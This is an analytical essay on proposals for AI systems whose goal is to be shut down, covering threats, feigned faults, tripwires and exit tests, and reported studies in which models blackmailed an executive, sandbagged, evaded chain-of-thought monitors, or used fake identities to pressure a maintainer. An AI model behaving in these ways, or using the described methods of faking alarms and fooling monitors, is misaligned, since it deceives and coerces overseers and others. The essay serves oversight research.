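The reader who disagreed with the critic suggested that people commit to complying immediately with any plausible threat from a shutdown-seeking AI. They would lose the use of that AI, but the reader thought the practice would push designers towards better-aligned systems over time. In a footnote to their paper, Goldstein and Robinson credit an anonymous reviewer with a similar idea. If people notice that an AI is trying to disempower humanity before shutting itself down, they can let it shut down immediately instead of trying to stop it.

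Such a policy removes most of the AI's reasons to do harm. The overseers press the button once the AI makes a plausible threat, so it no longer has to stop a pump to be believed, guess how much loss they will tolerate, or win a fight. The drawback is that the overseers give in to some threats they would otherwise have refused. In the waterworks example, they would give up $10 million of work to avoid an expected $6 million of damage, but the AI would not go on to cause harm to show that its threat was real.

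But threats then become the quickest way for the AI to get shut down. In the 200-day example, honest work was worth 0.819 to the patient AI and 0.134 to the impatient one. If a threat reliably brings shutdown after one day, it is worth 0.999 to the patient AI and 0.99 to the impatient one. Any AI that would rather stop sooner will make the threat as soon as it can, and the overseers will get only one day's work from it.

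How damaging this is depends on what counts as a "plausible" threat. If an alarming message is enough, any AI that can write one is useless under this policy. If overseers demand evidence that the AI could carry out its threat, an AI that falls just short of their standard has a reason to acquire a dangerous ability and demonstrate it. People who want the AI mainly as a tripwire might accept that, because it would shut down at about the point where it could seriously hurt somebody, which is roughly what the safe and the locked room are meant to achieve. But a useful AI will often have access to things that people care about, and that access alone may make its threats plausible.

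Goldstein and Robinson claimed in a draft that if an AI succeeded in manipulating people, it would only shut down, and people could start again with another. This is close to true when overseers give in at once, but not when the AI has to hurt people before they respond. The published paper drops the claim and separates two objections. The AI might be unsafe because it harms people to get shut down, or useless because people keep shutting it down. Immediate compliance does much to answer the first objection but makes the second worse. It also creates another danger, since firms that get no work from shutdown-seeking AIs may build AIs without the shutdown goal.

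An AI that runs something essential, such as the supply of medicines to hospitals, may be too important to switch off immediately. Its overseers would then be tempted to break their commitment, and an AI that expected this would again have reason to do harm. An outsider, such as a competitor, could also exploit the policy by forging a convincing threat from the AI to get the service shut down.

Overseers could make the opposite commitment, never to press the button in response to a threat. If the AI believed they would keep to it, it would have no reason to make threats. A government might adopt such a rule towards kidnappers, but it is much harder to adopt towards a dangerous machine, because overseers would have to leave the AI running when they had the best reason to turn it off. A third response that stopped the harm without granting the AI's wish would be better. One proposal is "slow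 shutdown", which leaves the AI on with almost no computing power. Another is to threaten the AI with a kind of shutdown that it wants to avoid. The critic did not know which response was best and left the question to the few researchers who study such problems.

### Are the overseers making a threat?

When the overseers promise to shut the AI down in return for work, they also use its wish to stop as leverage against it. A reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* pointed out that this looks like a threat, and that a sufficiently clever AI might refuse to give in to it. Zhang's post had briefly listed the same worry.

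The argument depends on which decision theory, or account of how an agent should choose, the AI follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action that will have the best effects given its current situation. The AI is already running, and people will shut it down if it works for them, so it works. The reader had in mind logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent also considers what its choice implies about how others will have predicted it. People have a reason to build the AI if it is the kind of agent that works in exchange for being shut down, but they have no reason to build one that refuses. An AI that would rather not exist should therefore refuse, because then it never has to exist.

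An invented example shows when this reasoning succeeds. Suppose the AI scores 0 if nobody runs it, −2 if it works for 200 days and then shuts down, and −10 if it refuses to work and people leave it running. Developers build it only if they predict that it will work. If their predictions are right 90% of the time, an AI disposed to work has a 90% chance of being built and expects −1.8. An AI disposed to refuse is built only by mistake, 10% of the time, and expects −1, so refusing is better. If the predictions are right only 70% of the time, the AI expects −1.4 from working and −3 from refusing, so working is better. The two options are equal when the predictions are right five times in six.

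This condition is hard to meet when developers barely understand how their systems work internally. The example also leaves out that developers can retrain a system that refuses to work during testing, and keep trying until they get one that complies.

The argument also assumes that the AI prefers never having existed to working and then shutting down. That fits an AI that loses points for every day it runs, but not one that scores only when it shuts down. The second AI can never score if nobody builds it, so the overseers' terms look to it more like an offer than a threat. Designers who worry about refusal therefore have a reason to reward shutting down rather than penalise running time. Zhang similarly suggested making the AI place a positive value on having been created.

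Zhang first replied that an AI that reasons about decision theory at all is already too capable and should shut itself down, leaving its task undone. The reader objected that choosing to work in order to earn a shutdown already takes this kind of reasoning, and that an AI that didn't reason about its choices would have to care about the task for its own sake. Zhang then said that this was the intention, and that the AI would want to do the task but would want to shut down more. The reader thought each such addition required assuming more control over the AI's goals, until designers might as well give it the goal they really wanted.

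If an AI refused, the outcome would depend on its other options. Zhang counted it as a success if the AI used the tripwire to shut itself down, since people would lose only the work. It would be a failure if the AI killed people for decision-theoretic reasons or built successors that did. Zhang accepted that the failure was possible but was not yet convinced that it was likely.

The reader tentatively thought that a simpler arrangement might work. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable AIs that wanted only to shut themselves down, and would ask them for no work. If one succeeded, the developers would know that systems above that level were too dangerous to use until they could align them. Zhang thought this "fire alarm" was better than the original idea because it required fewer assumptions. The AIs would have no work to refuse, but they would also have no honest way to earn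 their shutdown. An AI that couldn't reach the button would therefore still have a reason to put pressure on the people who could.

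## Could it fake a danger, and would anyone notice?

If overseers shut down any AI that looks dangerous, a shutdown-seeking AI can get what it wants by feigning danger, without hurting anyone or demanding anything. It only has to give its overseers false evidence that something is wrong, and a single message might be enough. Feigned danger does less direct harm than a threat or a real emergency, but overseers are more likely to miss the deception, because it works only if they believe the danger is real.

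### A rule that rewards looking dangerous

In an online exchange about tripwires, a forum user called markacochran proposed a "reward fuse". The AI earns its ordinary rewards until a tripwire detects that it has gone wrong. From then on, shutdown earns the highest reward available, so the AI switches itself off willingly. Someone pointed out in reply that if the AI expects more reward from shutdown, it will deliberately bring about the state that sets off the tripwire, and if it expects more from carrying on, it will try to fool the tripwire.

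markacochran then suggested an absolute prohibition on tripping the fuse, kept apart from the AI's ordinary scoring. The answer was that an AI able to foresee the switch must already place some value on the situations around it. Only false beliefs about what would happen could stop it from seeking or avoiding the switch more than its designers intended.

A shutdown-seeking AI is designed to expect more value from being shut down than from continuing to run. To get shut down, it can take the shortcut of faking the signs of a danger without creating the danger itself. It might fake a fault, a hostile motive or a coming disaster, and overseers can check some of these better than others.

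The AI can fake a fault by doing its work badly. Overseers can rerun the job on a saved copy, where a random hardware error probably won't recur. But a flaw in what the system has learned would recur, and so would a pretence, since the copy has the same goal and is in the same situation, so this test can't tell the two apart. A hostile motive is harder to check. The AI can write that it hates people or means to escape, and intentions leave few traces until somebody acts on them. Claims about a coming disaster are the easiest to test, because they concern the outside world. If the AI says it has tampered with a dam, engineers can inspect the dam, provided they have time.

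Designers can't just forbid the AI to report that something is wrong. Soares and colleagues want a correctable AI to tell its programmers when a safety measure breaks, and they note that an action can make a press of the shutdown button more likely without being manipulative. An honest fault report is one such action. Designers could penalise deception instead, but Soares and colleagues expect the AI would then search for unusual ways to change people's beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. One way might be to report only the most alarming flaws in a system. Any complicated system has real flaws, so the AI could do this without saying anything false.

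An AI could also learn to feign without planning to. Goldstein and Robinson recount a case in which programmers tried to train an AI to pick up a simulated ball. It learned instead to hover its hand in front of the ball, which made the people judging it think it had grasped it. If people reward a system with shutdown whenever it looks broken, it could likewise learn to look broken. If they promise shutdown in return for completed work, it could learn to make unfinished work look complete. Overseers therefore have to check the work, which can be hard for the jobs people would most want done, such as new research.

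### What an alarm is worth

This invented example illustrates how feigned danger affects a warning system. Suppose that 1% of a company's AIs are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds for 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 AIs, the alarm sounds for 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. An AI that sets off the alarm is therefore dangerous in 90 cases out of 288, or about 31%. This is less than an even chance, but about 31 times the overseers' estimate before the alarm.

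Now suppose that all the safe AIs want to be shut down and can set off the alarm 90% of the time. There are 8,910 alarms from safe AIs and, as before, 90 from dangerous ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is 90 in 9,000, or 1%, which was the overseers' estimate before the alarm. The absence of an alarm used to lower that probability to about 0.1%, but now leaves it at 1% too.

| Share of safe AIs that set off the alarm | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after silence |
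|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

The alarm loses most of its value as evidence of danger when only a small share of safe AIs can set it off. Once one in ten can, it is less than a third as informative as it was.

Whether overseers should respond to an alarm depends on the stakes. Suppose that shutting an AI down loses $10 million of work, and leaving a dangerous one running costs $200 million. Shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 5%. Overseers should therefore respond to alarms as long as fewer than about 17% of safe AIs set them off, and ignore alarms if more do. Ignoring alarms stops AIs from getting shut down by faking a danger, but it also leaves running 90 dangerous AIs that the alarm correctly identified, at a cost of $18 billion. Responding to every alarm would be worse, because the company would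 lose about $89 billion of work from safe AIs.

Feigned danger can therefore do harm even when it fails. The first few fakes get some AIs switched off, and people lose only the work those AIs would have done. Later fakes don't lead to a shutdown, but by then people ignore real alarms too. An AI would still have little reason to stop trying unless a failed attempt delayed its shutdown, as in the 200-day example.

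The example so far assumes that dangerous AIs set off the alarm as often as before. But training might have failed in many of them, so that they don't want to be shut down. As the reply to markacochran observed, an AI that would rather carry on has a reason to keep the tripwire quiet. If dangerous AIs set off the alarm only 30% of the time, while safe ones set it off 90% of the time, an alarm becomes evidence of safety. About 0.3% of the AIs that set it off are dangerous, compared with 6.6% of those that stay silent. Overseers using the 5% rule should then shut down the silent AIs and leave the others running. But shutdown-seeking AIs that knew this would stay silent too, and the overseers would need a new rule.

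Evidence that the AI can't influence is much more useful. Suppose the company has a second detector that no AI can influence, and it goes off for 60% of dangerous AIs and 2% of safe ones. It is less sensitive than the original alarm, but when it goes off, the probability of danger rises from 1% to 23%.

A faked danger may get the AI shut down even if overseers see through it. Conitzer argues that an ability to manipulate people should worry overseers, and that designers should make sure the AI can easily use that ability to reach its shutdown button. A convincing fake is good evidence of that ability. Overseers who discover one learn that the AI isn't broken in the way it pretended to be, but also that it can deceive people, which might be a better reason to switch it off. If they always switch it off for that reason, the AI can get shut down whether or not anyone believes the fake.

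### The reply that pressure is easy to detect

Goldstein and Robinson come close to claiming that overseers would notice. They write that "if the AI ever escapes our control, we will know it," because the AI will have switched itself off. They count it as an advantage that overseers would not have to spend resources watching a released AI directly.

Their claim is about escape, but someone could extend it to pressure. An AI that wants to keep running gains from hiding anything its overseers would object to. A shutdown-seeking AI that can't reach its button needs other people to press it, so it has to do something they notice. The shutdown itself is also hard to overlook, since a working system suddenly goes off. Conitzer similarly argues that ordinary tripwires are hard to build because designers may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection, whereas a shutdown-seeking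 AI wants its tripwire to work.

This is convincing when the AI gets through the barrier by itself. If a safe opens only to someone who can break its codes, an AI that opens it has almost certainly broken them, and a harmless AI can't easily fake that. Conitzer builds an informal theorem on this kind of evidence, with four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lesser set that is enough to reach the button.
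- Developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
- That AI, given the shutdown goal, immediately breaks out and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will have given warning first. Conitzer calls them "rather strong" and offers them mainly to show what could go wrong.

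Feigned danger makes two of these assumptions less plausible. The first requires that an AI can reach its button before it can manipulate people, which Conitzer counts as a dangerous ability. If it learns to fool its overseers first, it may get shut down without touching the barrier, and the developers won't get their warning. The last assumption weakens because developers who have seen many false alarms will be less willing to stop work after the next shutdown. Conitzer already worries that they would restart the system behind a stronger barrier without first studying what had happened, which would defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

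When the AI goes through people, they are bound to notice something, but they may not understand what they have noticed.

| Form of pressure | What someone must notice | What overseers may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The demand | Whether the AI can carry it out, and whether a colleague has received one |
| Manufactured emergency | The damage or the danger | Whether the AI caused it, and whether it meant to |
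| Feigned danger | The signs of danger | That the signs are false |
| Feigned success | Work that looks finished | That the work is bad or missing |

The reply is strongest for threats, since a threat that nobody receives is useless. But the threat has to reach only one person with access to the button. If the AI threatens to reveal that person's secrets, they have a reason to press the button quietly and give their colleagues some other explanation. The company would then have a record of the shutdown but not of the threat. The AI also decides when to announce a threat, and until then it has the same reason as any other AI to hide its preparations. If overseers find out only when the demand arrives, they are too late to prevent the threat.

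People would usually notice an emergency, but they might not see what caused it. To get shut down, the AI needs its overseers to trace the problem to it, but they don't have to realize that it acted on purpose. In the earlier example of the overheating chemical plant, the operators would switch the AI off whether they suspected a fault or sabotage. If they decided it was a fault, they would look for one that wasn't there, and might install the same AI again with new sensors.

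### When the deception succeeds

The reply fails almost by definition for feigned danger, because a deception usually doesn't work if the overseers detect it in time. When it does work, the failsafe seems to have succeeded, since the AI showed signs of danger, people turned it off, and nobody got hurt. The overseers may well cite the shutdown as proof that the system works.

A company can't tell how many dangers were faked just by counting the fakes it catches. Suppose it has shut down 100 AIs after alarms and later finds that 20 had nothing wrong with them. If it discovers every fake, the other 80 dangers were real. If it discovers only one fake in five, all 100 were fakes. Because 20 is consistent with both cases, the company needs some other way to estimate how many fakes it misses.

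If the deception works, the AI is shut down, which also means investigators can no longer question it. They may still have its records and a saved copy that they could start and question instead. But the copy also wants to be shut down, so its answers will depend on how it expects investigators to respond. Whatever the truth, it will confess to faking the fault if it expects a confession to bring shutdown, and insist the fault was real if it expects them to switch off only broken systems. They could promise shutdown in return for a true answer, but they would need another way to check it. Records made at the time are better evidence, as long as the AI had no control over them.

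This matters for Goldstein and Robinson's argument that a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. In their example, an AI makes disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. Anyone can see what it is doing, and the designers know what to change. If it had faked a fault and the designers had believed it, they would have fixed the wrong thing, and the next version would have had the same incentive. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that people let an AI shut down at once if it tries to disempower humanity, on the condition that "we are aware" of the attempt.

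### Testing for the goal by offering an exit

Overseers could interpret alarms better if they knew which of their AIs wanted to be shut down. According to a Slime Mold Time Mold post, this is easy to find out by giving the AI an opportunity to shut down and seeing whether it takes it. The post also warns that a machine can always lie about its goals, so an exit test is appealing because it relies on the AI's actions.

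The exit test has one advantage over most others. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson describe the "treacherous turn", in which a dangerous AI realises that developers are testing it and behaves like a safe one until they release it. Most tests require such an AI to behave well only for a short time, which barely hinders its goals, but an exit test requires it to switch itself off. For an AI that wants to make staples, that seems to mean no more staples, so it should refuse and reveal that it is dangerous.

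But an AI loses much less from being shut down if it expects to come back. Developers run the test because they want to use the system afterwards, so they will either restart it or test one copy and release others. An AI that cares only about how many staples exist doesn't mind which copy makes them, so it would give up one copy to get a thousand released. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown goal doesn't really help with the treacherous turn.

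Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that training has given an AI the shutdown goal, and that an AI with the goal takes the exit 99% of the time. If AIs with other goals take it only 5% of the time, an AI that takes the exit has a 95% chance of having the shutdown goal. But if AIs with other goals understand the test and take the exit 95% of the time, that chance is 51%, and the developers learn almost nothing from the test.

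An AI can also pass an exit test for the wrong reason without trying to deceive anyone. Slime Mold Time Mold's post takes examples from a list, compiled at DeepMind, of AI systems that followed the letter of their instructions but missed the point. One agent playing the video game *Road Runner* killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. A program called PlayFun died deliberately in *Bubble Bobble* because dying moved it to the place where the game brings players back. In both games death was a means to a better position, though the post treats these cases as signs that agents will readily choose death. Both agents would have passed an exit test.

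A third possibility is that the AI has the narrow goal mentioned earlier, of pressing a button only in the simulation where training rewarded it. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft expected this of models like Gato, a single DeepMind model trained on many different tasks, because such a model would detect almost instantly that it was in a different environment. Conitzer worries more generally that imperfect training may produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective in evaluations but doesn't elsewhere. Even if training gives an AI the right goal, Goldstein and Robinson admit that the goal could change later.

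The exit test is better at catching failed training than at confirming that training worked, because an AI that turns down a genuine exit probably doesn't have shutdown as its strongest goal. An AI that does have that goal might still refuse if it suspects a trick, or if it wants to stay off permanently and expects the developers to restart it.

Developers could also use a dummy shutdown button to test whether an AI wants to be shut down or has come to value pressing the button itself. Goldstein and Robinson borrow Descartes's argument that anyone who is thinking can be certain of existing, and suggest that an AI could be equally certain that it had not shut down. After pressing the dummy button, it would know that the button had failed. An AI that valued the pressing would probably press again, while one that wanted shutdown would look for another way to achieve it. But if the second AI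 remembered the test, it would have grounds to doubt its overseers' promise to switch it off, which is its only reason to do honest work.

Even with a perfectly reliable exit test, overseers couldn't determine whether a particular alarm was false. They would know that an AI that passed wanted to be shut down and so had a motive to fake danger, which would help them decide how sceptical to be about its alarms.

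### How far can developers read a model's reasoning?

A fake alarm may look the same as a real one from outside, but the AI reaches it by different reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can read this text or have another model scan it for signs of trouble, and a plan to fake a fault might appear there.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. The underperformance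 result is the most relevant to feigned danger, because doing poor work on purpose is very close to imitating a fault.

Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from the model's safety documentation, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the documentation reports significantly lower monitorability in a full-context measure for most output lengths.

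OpenAI gives several reasons not to overinterpret this. It found no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

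The last figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, for the same reason that 20 discovered fakes are. Fewer flags can mean that a model behaves better or that the monitors detect less, and both may have happened with Astra.

Some researchers had expected this kind of monitoring to be temporary. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that runs a model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, which might eventually leave people unable to follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo,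 who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Even if developers could read every word of its chain of thought, a shutdown-seeking AI might mislead them. If overseers shut down any AI whose reasoning looks dangerous, a model with enough control over that text could get itself shut down by writing out a false plan. It could also leave out a real one. OpenAI describes tests for models that hide misbehaviour, which is the natural thing to look for in a system that wants to avoid correction. A developer of shutdown-seeking AIs would also have to test for models that invent misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes from its own results that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought, and a developer of shutdown-seeking AIs would need them even more.

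### What happens if overseers catch every fake

Better detection would make alarms useful again, but it wouldn't remove the AI's wish to be shut down. Under their rule, the overseers would still shut down any AI that was truly dangerous. The warning to markacochran was that an AI might cause the bad state itself, and an AI that can't fake a danger without being caught has more reason to do that.

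The patient AI from the 200-day example has a daily discount factor of 0.999, and honest work is worth 0.819 to it. Suppose it could feign a fault on day 5 with a 90% chance of success, or spend 60 days arranging a real emergency with an 80% chance. If either attempt failed, its overseers would keep it running until day 400. The feigned fault is worth 0.963 and the real emergency 0.887, so the AI chooses to feign the fault, and nobody gets hurt.

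If the overseers can expose every fake but don't shut the AI down for trying, feigning a fault only delays shutdown until day 400, which is worth 0.670. The AI's best option is then to cause a real emergency, which still beats honest work. In this example, better detection leads the AI to create actual danger instead of telling a harmless lie. The AI would choose work only if the emergency's chance of success fell below about 55%, or if its overseers offered an earlier shutdown for finished work.

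## What do experiments on present AI systems show?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given an AI system the goal of being shut down and then recorded whether it put pressure on its overseers. That includes the simplest version, telling a language model in its prompt that its goal is to be shut down. Conitzer thinks it conceivable that a current language model given such a prompt would spend all its time looking for ways to switch itself off, but nobody seems to have published a test of that either.

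Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately. Some have tested whether models will threaten people to achieve a goal, and others have tested how well models can change people's minds. A few have looked at whether models end their own work when given the option.

### Willingness to threaten people

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that read the company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, the prompt told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace Alex that same day with a system with the opposite goal. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

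Anthropic ran each model 100 times, and 15 of the 16 blackmailed Kyle at least once, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair against him in 96 runs each, and GPT-4o did so in 15. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model that didn't, blackmailed him in 12% of runs after Anthropic added slightly to the prompt.

Anthropic then tested the two possible motives separately. One version kept the threat of replacement but gave Alex no goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities as the old one. Another version gave Alex its goal and guaranteed that it would not be replaced. Alex worked for a military contractor in this version, and a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal asked it for secret blueprints.

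| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The last column is the most relevant to a shutdown goal, because a shutdown-seeking AI doesn't want to survive. GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints in almost every run when only its goal was at stake, though it never blackmailed Kyle when the only threat was its own replacement. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because leaking and blackmail are different acts. Still, all 16 models leaked the blueprints at least occasionally when their own survival wasn't at stake.

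When Anthropic removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents, in a single run. Apart from that run, the models acted against the company only when they faced some kind of conflict. A shutdown-seeking AI that is blocked from shutting itself down is always in conflict with its overseers.

The model's goal also affected how often it leaked the blueprints. Anthropic ran the blueprint test on Claude Opus 4 with each of eight goals. The model leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. None of the eight goals was to be shut down. An AI that wanted only to be shut down would have no ethical principles among its goals to restrain it.

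Some runs involved deception as well as threats. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system, wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair, and invented a company policy that required it to tell her. In its written reasoning, it planned to create a personal crisis that would distract Kyle from wiping the system. This resembles a manufactured emergency, except that its purpose was to keep the model running.

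In the most extreme version, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs even when the scenario gave them no reason to let Kyle die. Seven of the remaining ten models cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

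### How far to trust the blackmail results

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts in these scenarios until two Claude models behaved harmfully. They also removed the honest alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. The affair and the planned replacement appeared close together, which may have prompted the models to use the affair to stop the replacement, as a character in a story would. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use when it published the study.

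Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in an evaluation. That could mean the tests understate the danger, but what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour, and Anthropic draws no firm conclusion. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, reports that telling models they might be in an evaluation made them behave only slightly better, and they still did harm at a high rate.

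Direct orders reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. An order not to disclose confidential information reduced the rate of leaks from 96% to 75%.

According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 traced much of the earlier blackmail and scheming to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. Operators of ordinary assistants can leave this language out, but the result is less reassuring about shutdown-seeking AIs, because the proposal depends on giving the AI a single goal, or one that outranks all its others.

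The 16 models are also old. Their developers have since released much more capable models, trained in different ways, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would resort to blackmail.

### Ability to influence people

An AI that is willing to pressure its overseers must also be good at it to succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

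In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

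The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely correlated with how far people's opinions moved.

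False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing them, since whether they felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An AI feigning danger to alarm its overseers could send them a long list of real and invented faults, and messages dense with claims worked best in these experiments. Overseers would have some advantages over the participants, though, because they could inspect the system before deciding and would know that the AI wanted to be switched off.

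In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

Much of this difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. That share is the more relevant figure for a shutdown, because an overseer's decision to shut down an AI is also a yes-or-no choice.

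Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would not protect overseers much, since a shutdown-seeking AI needs to convince them only until they press the button. Making them wait a day first might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions immediately and then months later, so their results don't show how much the effect fades in a day.

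The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about decisions that cost them at most £1, and the AI was following instructions to persuade them. The experiments therefore measure what AI can do when asked, not what it would choose to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how well they work, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. A model might score high on one measure and low on the other. A persuasive AI that wanted to be shut down would have its own reason to persuade people.

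### An agent that pressured a stranger

In July 2026, AI agents pressured real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

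In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, a change that needed a human maintainer's approval. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

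This agent needed a person's approval to get what it wanted, much as a shutdown-seeking AI would have to get past its overseer to reach its button. It used deception to finish its task, not to get itself shut down. The task's difficulty probably contributed, since in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope. This fits the argument that an AI will turn to pressure when honest work looks like a poor way to reach its goal. But difficulty is not the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

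The incident gives mixed support to the reply that pressure is easy to detect. The maintainer spotted the bad code, and a member of the public who suspected a malicious file opened it in a secure environment, but the people under pressure had no control over the agents. AISI could stop the agents but did not know about the pressure until its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and the unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July.

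One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Conitzer speculates that shutdown-seeking AIs might cooperate in a similar way. Under some decision theories, such an AI has a reason to help others get shut down, because its doing so is evidence that similar AIs will help it. The agents in AISI's exercise had a more ordinary reason to cooperate, since they were all attempting the same challenge.

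AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It can't yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people and when they thought they were in a fictional test.

### Models that choose to stop

There is much less evidence about AI systems that seek their own termination. The game-playing agents described earlier, which died on purpose in *Road Runner* and *Bubble Bobble*, did so because death left them in a better position. By contrast, in an experiment Conitzer cites, agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations learned to avoid dying, because death only returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew well. In each case the agents' behaviour depended on the position they would be in after dying, and none of them acted to end the game for its own sake.

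Language models provide a closer comparison. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let models leave a conversation by calling a software tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to leave. The researchers then had the models continue real conversations between users and other chatbots.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of these conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and her co-authors think these figures are too high. Models were more likely to leave when the earlier replies came from a different model, which could inflate the rates by a factor of up to four, and the direct question had a false-positive rate of 22%. After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimate that the models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

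Models left conversations when users were abusive or asked for something harmful, and also for odder reasons. One Qwen model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to help. Models also left up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, without having refused anything.

As of July 2025, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations. It instructed the model to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone might be at risk of suicide or violence.

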